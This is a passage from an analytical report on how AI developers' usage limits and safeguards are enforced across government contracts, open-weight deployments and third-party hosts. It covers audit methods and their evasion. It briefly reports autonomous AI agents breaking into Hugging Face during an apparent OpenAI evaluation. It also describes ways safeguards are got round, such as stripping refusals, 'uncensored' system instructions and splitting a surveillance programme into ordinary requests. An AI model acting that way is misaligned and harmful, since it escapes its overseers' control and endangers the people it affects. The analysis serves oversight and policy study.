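Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these claims, since it was defending itself against the suggestion that it might sabotage the military. But the government and its contractors had the machines and a strong reason to look for a back door. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence, and it treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. That is good evidence, although it does not mean that an engineer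 inspected the systems for the judge. It remains good evidence even though two courts disagreed about whether the designation was lawful, as recorded in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

Anthropic has very little control over Claude on these networks. It cannot read the prompts or the risk scores, suspend a user, or shut the model down. It can shape the answers only through the training it did beforehand. The court called the usage policy for the department's work "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means.

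Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare therefore depend on the contract, the model's trained refusals and the customer's assurances. The contract helps only if Anthropic learns of a breach. Anthropic could then sue or withhold the next version, but the existing copy would keep working. Withholding updates would put pressure on a customer that wants the best available model, but slowly.

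Trained refusals are poorly suited to these two limits. A model can refuse an order that openly describes a forbidden use, but it usually has only the text it is given, which may not show whether a set of phone records belongs to Americans or whether a person will check a target before a weapon fires. An agency could also divide a surveillance programme into thousands of ordinary requests to summarise documents. The CDC's experience also suggests that Claude Gov refuses less than the commercial model.

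The department, as the customer, and its contractors are best placed to notice a breach. Anthropic has to take their word or hope that a journalist or whistleblower finds out. Outside tests of what a host is running would not help much without the host's permission. Anthropic therefore had to admit, as part of its best defence against the charge of sabotage, that it could not enforce its own limits.

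Better engineering alone will not solve this problem, because a military has good reasons to refuse even a trusted supplier remote access to a classified system. But the department could share the ability to monitor use without sharing the ability to stop it. For instance, an inspector with the right clearance could read the risk scores without Anthropic gaining any ability to interfere.

### Open-weight models

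A developer loses the most control when it publishes a model's weights. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, end a customer's access and withdraw the model. People who download the weights can inspect and adapt them, but they can also modify the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Anthropic makes much the same points in its position on open weights, though it sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the matter.

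Trained refusals still travel with published weights, but anyone with a copy can remove them. In modeling release policies, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers will strip the default safeguards, though the defaults may still deter casual misuse. In the earlier calculation, a determined user can switch from the model that refuses 90% of requests to the one that refuses 20%, but many people will not bother to.

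A host can restore some protection. Ansari notes that further training removes controls inside the model, but controls outside it can persist. AWS can therefore monitor and suspend Qwen3 users on Bedrock whether or not the model's refusals still work. A person who runs the model on their own computer, however, is both host and user, so nobody else holds any of the three powers.

It is hard to find out how many people use this freedom to weaken safeguards. One attempt is *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices. They looked for machines running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but a user can expose it to the whole internet by changing one setting.

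Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. More than a third appeared in the scans only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. At least 201 machines had standard "uncensored" system instructions, which tell the model to disregard its safeguards. That is about 0.1% of the total, but the researchers call this a lower bound because they could read only the instructions that machines returned when queried.

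Press coverage of the study gave a broader measure. The researchers could reportedly read the system instructions on about a quarter of the machines, and *Open Source AI Creates Big Security Risks Beyond Tech Guardrails* reports that roughly 7.5% of those visible deployments were potentially harmful. Together, the two figures would imply about 3,300 machines, far more than 201, probably because instructions can be potentially harmful without telling the model to drop its safeguards.

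Neither number measures misuse. The scans recorded instructions rather than users' requests, and some people may want an "uncensored" model for fiction or out of curiosity. A machine with harmless instructions may also be running a model that someone has already altered to remove its refusals. The study missed every machine that its owner kept off the public internet, which is Ollama's default setting. The study is good evidence that some people switch safeguards off in a standard way, but it doesn't show how common this is.

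The study is more informative about enforcement. By one classification, 56% of the machines were on telecom networks, which include home internet connections. The researchers could not classify the network in 16% to 19% of cases, depending on the method. A cloud company can shut down a customer's rented machine, but often nobody has the right to do the same to a computer in a house. Llama was the most common model family on the exposed machines, and Meta has no technical way to switch those copies off.

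### Hugging Face's change of model

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which distributes open AI models and datasets, discovered that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the security team used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code.

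The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines. In a few hours, the team completed work that it said would usually take days. No attacker data or exposed credentials left the company in the process.

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, developed GLM-5.2. Forkast reports that Z.ai released it in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use and contains no usage policy. Hugging Face did not name the models that had blocked its requests, and Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) mentions only a model from a leading US company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The source of the attack was also unknown until a few days after the disclosure, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its models.

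It is unclear whether filters or trained refusals blocked the analysis. If filters were responsible, the same commercial model might have done the work on a host without them. If trained refusals were responsible, changing hosts would not have helped, and Hugging Face would have needed a different version of the model or a different model.

Circumventing a constraint means using another route to reach a result it was meant to prevent, without a permitted exception. Hugging Face did not do this. The safeguards were meant to stop attackers from getting help, and they blocked Hugging Face, a defender, by mistake because attackers and defenders were submitting the same kind of text. Hugging Face also did not obtain the provider's model elsewhere, so the provider's limits stayed intact. On Azure, by contrast, military customers could get OpenAI's own models while OpenAI banned their military use.

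The case would be harder to classify if an attacker had switched models. Someone whom Claude refuses to help break into a company may get that help from an open-weight model, and the result is then what Anthropic's safeguards were meant to prevent. It makes more sense to call this substitution, although the definition, read literally, seems to cover it. Anthropic can promise only how its own models will behave and who may use them, and the attacker avoids the effect of Anthropic's limit without making Anthropic break it.

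Users who have accepted a limit themselves cannot use this defence. An agency that has promised not to use AI for mass surveillance breaks that promise if it does so with any model.

A developer's safeguards are less valuable when people can substitute another model, and attackers and defenders may not find substitutes equally fast. Commey compares how quickly each group replaces a model that its developer withholds. Restriction gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster. For illustration, Commey assumes rates that correspond to an average of about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. Commey stresses that casual misuse or irreversible harm can still justify restriction. Hugging Face found its substitute much faster, but its business is handling open models, and many victims of an attack would have neither the machines nor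 the staff to run one.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but it advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly recommends testing commercial models on real malicious files in advance and keeping a local model available. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* cites the need for local models in such work as evidence that commercial safeguards suit the typical consumer but serve regulated professionals badly.

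Developers could meet some of this need by giving verified security teams a less restricted version of a model on a hosted service, where the host could still see and stop misuse. But the teams would have to send the attacker's data and any stolen credentials to another company, which Hugging Face was glad to avoid.

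## How to tell which model and safeguards a host is running

A customer who rents a model usually has to rely on the host's description of what is running. A model name such as Llama 3.1 does not show whether the host has compressed the weights, added instructions or switched off a filter. A safety evaluation covers one combination of weights, instructions and filters, and its results may not hold for another.

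### One name, many configurations

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, use the word "configuration" for a combination that includes a model's weights, the safeguards around them, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, the serving software and the hardware. For ordinary software, a security warning names the affected version of a program, and a hash, a short code computed from a file, changes if anyone alters the file. People can use these to check whether the warning applies to their copy. They can't make the same check from a hosted model's name, because the host can keep the name while changing almost everything behind it.

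Ristea and Mavroudis argue that every safety claim about a hosted model asserts both that a tested configuration behaved in a certain way and that the model's name still leads to that configuration. If the second part is false, the result may be true of the system the evaluators tested, but nobody can tell whether it is true of the system they are using. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

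The same problem arises when a second company hosts an open-weight model. A customer using that host may rely on evaluations that researchers ran on the developer's own service. But the host may have removed the safeguards or quantised the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the customer cannot apply the results to the other host without independent evidence that the two services are equivalent. They extend the point to closed models, such as OpenAI's on Azure. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of hosted open-weight models, similarly concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify what an application is using.

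A developer could label each configuration, and OpenAI has tried something similar. Its older API returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code that identifies the setup that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 codes for each of six OpenAI model names, using the same prompt and settings every time. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o from May 2024, returned 37, and its most common code accompanied only 18.8% of its answers.

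OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, so many of these changes may have had no effect on behaviour. But the code changes so often that an auditor cannot use it to check whether the configuration they tested is still in use. OpenAI's documentation now marks the field as deprecated.

### Comparing a host's answers with a reference copy

Without a reliable label, an auditor can compare behaviour. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so even two identical copies give different answers to the same prompt. The auditor has to find out whether the host's answers differ from the original's by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that later audits have built on:

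1. Choose a set of prompts, ideally ones that resemble the intended use.
2. Send each prompt several times to a reference copy, such as the developer's published weights running on the auditor's own machine.
3. Send the same prompts to the host, with the same settings.
4. Measure how much the two sets of answers differ.
5. Estimate how often a difference at least that large would arise if both sets came from the same model.

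Finally, the auditor can pool all the answers, divide them at random into two groups and measure the difference again, repeating this many times. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the original groups did, chance is a poor explanation for the original difference.

For example, suppose an auditor sends one borderline request ten times to a reference copy and ten times to a host. The reference copy refuses nine times and the host's copy three times, a difference of six. There are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 answers into two groups of ten, and in 3,652 of them the groups differ by at least six refusals:

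3,652 ÷ 184,756 ≈ 0.02

If the two copies were the same, a gap this large would arise about 2% of the time. Auditors often take a probability below 5% as evidence of a real difference, so this host would fail. But small samples can easily miss large changes. With four refusals instead of three, the probability would be 5.7% and the host would pass, even though it refused less than half as often as the reference copy.

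Counting refusals also ignores most of the text. Gao and colleagues line up two answers and count the positions where they match. They average this count over pairs of reference answers, pairs of host answers and mixed pairs, and then calculate:

difference = reference average + host average − 2 × mixed average

If both copies are the same, pairs with one answer from each copy match about as often as pairs from a single copy, and the result is close to zero. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation or a hidden watermark. It also detected further training more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Harmless prompts might therefore be enough to detect that a host has retrained a model to weaken its refusals.

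### What the audits found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular host. The endpoints covered four Llama models and nine hosts. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both Meta's full-precision weights and a commonly accepted lower-precision version. Eleven endpoints failed, with the most failures at Perplexity and Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft's Azure service and Together AI passed every test. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, but the researchers published their code, so others can check the result. Each audit cost less than $1.

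A failed test does not prove that the host committed fraud or that the model has become more dangerous. Hosts change models to save money, although only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Some differences were large. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A host can deceive an auditor in several ways. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a quantised copy of a large Llama model with answers from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and use the genuine model only for those. Asking a model what it is helps even less, because the host can instruct it to give another name.

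Log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, allow a stronger check. They are sensitive to small changes in the weights, though hardware and software differences also affect them slightly. The check needs a reference copy of the weights and a host that releases log probabilities. Cai and colleagues listed Bedrock and Anthropic among the services that released none in March 2025.

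An honest host can also seem to be running a substitute model, because hosts may choose their own settings, discourage repeated words or add default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a way to allow for this. The auditor runs the claimed model and calculates how unlikely each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it. Different settings tend to shift the likelihood of all the answers together, so the auditor corrects for the shift and then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. A substitute model should produce more of these.

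The company tested its method on 26 honest endpoints that served a Qwen or a Gemma model, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. It also tested whether the method could catch a host that replaced 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the method caught the host at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two older tests, including a version of Gao and colleagues', never caught the host after the company adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

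The results are promising, but the company tested its own method against its own adaptations of competing ones. In one set-up, an earlier Qwen model of the same size, taken from the developer's own platform, supplied 10% of the answers, and the method never detected it, even with 400 requests. Closely related models are therefore still hard to detect, and a host that wants to save money without attracting attention would probably substitute one.

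The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to models in places the developer does not serve and do not disclose how they obtain that access. Researchers had used these services for 187 academic papers. Most of these researchers worked in regions such as China, where developers restrict access. Blocking a region can therefore push users towards sellers who are harder to check than Microsoft or AWS.

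In late 2025 Zhang and colleagues audited three of these services across 24 endpoints. They fingerprinted each endpoint by asking it carefully chosen questions and matching the answers to known models. Eleven endpoints failed. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. The method was right 96% of the time on systems the researchers had set up themselves, so its errors probably do not explain most of the failures. But three resellers cannot represent the whole market, let alone the large cloud companies.

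Even the right model may not perform as expected. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its score on a set of medical questions fell from about 84% on Google's service to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering.

### Testing the safeguards

A host could pass an identity test with all its filters switched off. To test the filters, an auditor has to send requests they should block. The form of a refusal is a clue to whether a filter or the model itself stopped the request. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle several kinds of media, separates system-level refusals, where the service returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it cannot help. If a developer's own service returns errors for certain requests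 and a partner's service returns written refusals, the partner may be running the model without the filter.

A model's refusals depend on the service running it as well as on its weights. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 18 leading models on biology questions, advises readers to treat its results as describing a route of access rather than a model's weights. Almost all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code, which suggests that they came from a few standard responses rather than from the model's judgement of each case. If so, Claude's refusals may differ from one service to another.

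Refusals also vary by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four small open-weight models with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). Depending on the model, between 6.7% and 12% of prompts produced highly inconsistent decisions about whether to refuse. An auditor therefore needs to send each prompt several times, and a host may appear to have weakened a model's safeguards when it has only changed the temperature. An auditor who sends hundreds of harmful requests without the host's permission also looks like an attacker, and may lose the account before finishing.

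Zhang and colleagues found that models attacked through resellers could score higher or lower for harmfulness than on the developer's own service. When requests were disguised with reversed text, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's service and about 0.67 on the resellers'. With another disguise, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 on OpenAI's service and 0.04 at one reseller. The resellers' Gemini scores may be lower only because a weakened model failed to understand the disguised requests. A researcher who tested Gemini through a reseller would have underestimated the risk from the official model.

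### Hardware attestation

Attestation provides evidence about the configuration itself, so the auditor does not have to infer it from behaviour. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot secretly read or change. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how this could work for a model with secret weights. In outline:

1. As the protected machine starts, its hardware records hashes of the software it loads, including the program that serves the model.
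2. The program computes a hash of the model's weights.
3. The hardware signs a statement that includes these hashes.
4. The customer or auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

The program's source code has to be open, because a dishonest program could report one set of weights and use another, but the weights can stay secret. An auditor could evaluate them once and publish a certificate for their hash. Customers of any host could then check whether they were getting the weights the auditor had tested.

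A valid attestation statement proves that a particular machine loaded particular software and weights. It covers a filter only if the filter is part of the recorded software, so a filter on another machine would need its own statement. The host might also run a second copy of the model without filters. If the protected machine signs every answer, customers can confirm that it handled their own requests, but not that it handled anyone else's.

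Attestation does not show who is using the model or why, so a hospital and a surveillance agency could receive identical statements. Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and Ristea and Mavroudis warn that it gives no protection against a host that controls the whole attestation system.

The slowdown seems tolerable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip and found that protection reduced its total output by about 3% when it handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled one. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical alternative, can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but they are far too slow. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates that proving a single token (a word or part of a word) takes hundreds to thousands of seconds for models about the size of Llama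 2.

Hardware that supports attestation is already on the market, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. But in May 2026 Ristea and Mavroudis wrote that attestation at commercial scale would need considerable engineering and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI. It is unclear how many hosts offer attestation.

### Who can run which check

A developer is usually best placed to check a commercial host because it has the original weights, knows which safeguards to expect and can often buy access. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, has built tools for this. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, adapted from one of them, sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and checks whether the model calls outside software in the same way as on Moonshot's own service. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* adds tests of images and long answers, and includes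 a promise of a public leaderboard of hosts.

The leaderboard should encourage hosts to fix mistakes, but these tests measure accuracy and might not reveal a missing filter. A dishonest host could also prepare for prompts it knows in advance. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two sets of prompts, a public one that anyone can repeat and a private one that changes over time. A host that passes the public set but fails the private one has probably prepared for the public prompts.

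Customers can compare a host's open-weight model with the published weights. For a closed model, they have to compare one service with another, for example by sending the same prompts to Claude on Bedrock and on Anthropic's API. A difference would mean that the services were not equivalent, but customers still wouldn't know which one had changed or why.

Public bodies that buy access as ordinary customers can see no more of what a host is running than other customers can. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing language models, acknowledges that the site's operators cannot verify whether a closed service's answer comes from the model alone. It adds that some hosts may quantise open-weight models without disclosing it. A regulator would be able to check more if it had the power to demand attestation or inspect a host's records.

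| Check | Developer | Customer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare answers with a reference | Yes, if it can get access to the host's service | Yes for open-weight models; otherwise only against another service | As for a customer, unless the developer supplies a reference |
| Test refusals and filters | Yes, if it can get access | Yes, at the risk of suspension | Yes, preferably with the host's permission |
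| Verify attestation | If the host offers it | If the host offers it | If the host offers it or the law requires it |
| Inspect settings and logs | If its contract allows | Rarely | If the law allows |

Most of these checks do not work on a classified network, because neither the developer nor independent researchers can log in to send test prompts. The Pentagon's own tests of Claude protect the Pentagon from receiving a faulty version, but they do not help Anthropic unless the Pentagon shares the results.

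The Pentagon could in principle use attestation to show which model and safeguards it is running without revealing what its analysts had asked, because the signed statement contains hashes and no prompts. It would need suitable machines, and it would have to accept that outsiders might learn when it updated them. Anthropic would also have to consider that a state is far more able than an ordinary host to tamper with hardware in its own buildings.

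Even a perfect statement would show only that the Pentagon was running the model and risk monitor Anthropic had supplied, not whether anyone was using them for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

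## Exceptions and waivers in government contracts

An agency may have a developer's permission to use a model in a way the developer's public rules forbid. Suppose a newspaper reports that an intelligence agency has used a model to search foreigners' messages, although the model's usage policy bans surveillance. The developer may have agreed to this, openly or secretly, or may not know about it. Outsiders see the same forbidden use in each case, but it reflects very differently on the developer and the agency.

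### Five explanations for a forbidden use

An exception is an agreement by the developer that a customer may do something the developer's general policy forbids. It is published if the developer has announced it and unpublished if not. In a waiver of safeguards, the developer gives up a protection around the model or agrees to adjust it on request, for example by switching off a filter or supplying a version that refuses less.

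The other two explanations involve no agreement to relax the limit. There may be a gap, where nobody applied the limit to the route the customer used. For example, OpenAI banned military use in 2023, but Microsoft sold the same models under its own terms. Or the customer may have accepted the limit and broken it, which is a breach.

Four questions usually tell these apart.

| | Did the developer know of the use? | Did it agree? | Did it tell the public? | Can it still enforce the limit? |
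|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published exception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for the permitted use, but for all others |
| Unpublished exception | Yes | Yes | No | Not for the permitted use, but for all others |
| Waiver of safeguards | It knew that misuse would become easier | Yes, to weaker safeguards | Sometimes | On paper, with fewer means of preventing or noticing a violation |
| Gap | Perhaps | No | Usually not | No, because the user never accepted the limit |
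| Breach | Usually not at first | No | Only if it finds out and chooses to | Yes, once it finds out |

An exception changes what a customer is allowed to do, while a waiver changes what the system will block. A customer can have one without the other. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT for "all lawful uses" through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for its staff. But Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard safeguards in place. The model might therefore still refuse uses that the agreement allowed.

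Developers can also grant waivers openly. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* describes programmes through which people working in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for access with "adjusted safeguards". Readers of the policy therefore know that some customers have weaker filters and roughly why.

Cases are hardest to classify when a developer learns of a gap and leaves it open. The gap does not become an exception, because the developer has not agreed to it by staying silent. But the distinction between a gap and an exception helps the developer less the longer it knows about the gap and continues to advertise the limit.

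### Anthropic's 2024 exceptions

In June 2024 Anthropic made two of its Claude 3 models available to US intelligence agencies through AWS. Its announcement, *Expanding Access to Claude for Government*, describes "contractual exceptions" to its usual terms that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Examples include combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

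Anthropic agreed to this exception and announced it publicly, and its other limits still bound the agencies by contract. But Anthropic gave foreign intelligence analysis only as an example of what it had allowed, and did not promise to publish every exception.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated March, explains how the company decides whether to grant a government agency an exception. Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and whether the model suits the task. It also considers the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic applies them itself and does not name the agencies that have met them.

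The page also limits the exceptions to models at ASL-2, the level below the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic began applying in 2025. Read literally, the page therefore did not cover the models that needed ASL-3 protections, which were among Anthropic's most capable. If an agency used one of those models for intelligence work, either it had an exception that Anthropic had not described or the page was out of date. The second seems more likely, but an outsider cannot be sure.

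Anthropic's later contracts with the Pentagon are not public. Anthropic has stated that they never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator Zvi, reports that the contract expressly prohibited both. It also describes filters that could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. The California court's later finding that Anthropic had no access to the deployed system is hard to reconcile with that description and is better evidence.

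### What "any lawful use" means

In his January 2026 AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected suppliers' limits on lawful military use. He gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services and wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

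A customer normally has to obey both the law and the supplier's rules. An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's rules, which leaves the law as the only limit. Defense One (2026) takes the clause to mean that a military use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general.

American procurement law does not require such a clause. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), by the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman, points out that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, the seller's standard terms are the starting point. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, were "other transactions", a type of agreement outside the main federal purchasing rules. The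 two sides negotiate the terms of these agreements, so a company may ask for limits and the Pentagon may refuse to buy.

The clause matters most where no law forbids a use, because the clause then permits it. American agencies, for example, can lawfully buy people's personal records from data brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune that an agency that used AI to analyse enough of these records might in effect be conducting mass surveillance (*OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave much the same example in an interview reported by The Decoder, and added that the practice had never been useful before. Without AI, it would have taken an impossible number of analysts, so legislators had little reason to forbid it.

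The Pentagon's own policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, sets some of the limits on its autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. In June 2026, President Trump ordered it to do so within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). If a supplier's only limit is that use must be "lawful", its customer may therefore be able to change what that limit means.

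The government also decides, at least at first, whether a use is lawful. Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that a contractor who disagrees usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. Under an "other transaction" agreement, the contractor may not have even that remedy unless the parties agreed on one.

Repeating the law in a contract can still help a little. OpenAI could not normally sue over a violation of someone else's rights under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. But if the government had promised OpenAI that it would respect the amendment, OpenAI could sue for breach of contract.

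Similar wording has spread quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. By May 2026 eight companies, including Microsoft, AWS and Nvidia, had signed agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified military networks, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Microsoft and AWS run other developers' models, so the standard now covers some third-party hosts.

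### OpenAI's February 2026 agreement

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February 2026, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three "red lines" that bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system.

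OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon contract, and the restrictions in them are narrower than the company's red lines. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but may not let it independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the published ban does not apply. The original surveillance clause also forbade only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which it defined by reference to existing laws. Tillipman concludes that the published text gave OpenAI no independent right to prohibit a lawful use.

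OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Tillipman notes that the published text dates Directive 3000.09 to January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version, but OpenAI has not published the wording that would settle which version applies. Trump's order to rewrite the directive has made this more pressing. If OpenAI is right, the 2023 version still governs the use of its models, whatever the Pentagon has replaced it with.

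On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment to its Pentagon agreement under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", including tracking Americans with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that such use would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

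Some critics think the amendment adds very little. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as leaving interpretation to the Pentagon. Because of the word "intentionally", the amendment may also not cover a search for foreign suspects that happens to produce a detailed picture of the Americans they know. EFF, a digital rights group, calls such drafting "weasel words".

The objection to "intentionally" is a good one, but OpenAI probably obtained a limit on purchased data that is stricter than the law. The law lets agencies buy such data, but the amendment forbids them to use it with OpenAI's models to monitor Americans deliberately. The clause cannot merely repeat the law, because its mention of purchased data would then achieve almost nothing.

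OpenAI relies even more on technical control. It says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters and other safeguards around the model, and that the models run only in the cloud. Its own security-cleared staff are involved, and it can update the filters and independently check whether anyone has crossed a red line. If this is accurate, OpenAI can see and shape what happens on a classified network in ways that Anthropic cannot. Running only in the cloud also keeps the model off drones and other devices, but it may not rule out autonomous weapons altogether, since a weapon with a data link could presumably receive instructions from a model elsewhere.

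Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the agreement's most meaningful protection, because a filter can block a use before it happens. But if a filter blocks a lawful request, one part of the agreement seems to favour the Pentagon and another seems to favour OpenAI, and the public does not know which part prevails.

Government policy since then favours the Pentagon. In the June memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the agencies depend on. Agencies must also try to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency may grant a supplier a waiver for up to a year.

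OpenAI could reply that refusing one request does not disable a system, or that the government knew about the filters when it signed. Altman did not sound very confident that OpenAI would win such a dispute. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would persuade the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them".

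### The text on "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One of them cast doubt on OpenAI's account of its safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, under which the company was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

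OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. A spokesperson said the document appeared to be an early draft by the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon had removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it does not cover versions that have since been replaced.

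There are reasons to doubt both denials. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was labelled a draft. OpenAI and the government had also both signed a separate document, dated 6 February, agreeing to an expanded P00003. The Justice Department lawyer handling the lawsuit first confirmed that the disputed text was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said some days afterwards that the text was not final. The lawyer promised to supply the correct document but gave no date.

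OpenAI's account could still be true, because government offices sometimes release the wrong file and a lawyer may confirm a document without checking it against the original. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the lawsuit does not change what the document contains. The signed P00003 would settle the matter, but neither party had given it to The Intercept.

The text is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, and OpenAI concedes this in its explanation. It does not establish that OpenAI supplied one. If the company did agree to the clause on 6 February, it accepted a waiver about three weeks before telling the public that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards.

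A model with a low refusal rate may still have safeguards, although Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that a low rate probably means few or none. A model could refuse less because its developer had trained it to recognise legitimate government work, and separate filters could still block some requests. The implications for safeguards depend largely on which refusals the Pentagon wanted to reduce, but the released text does not specify them.

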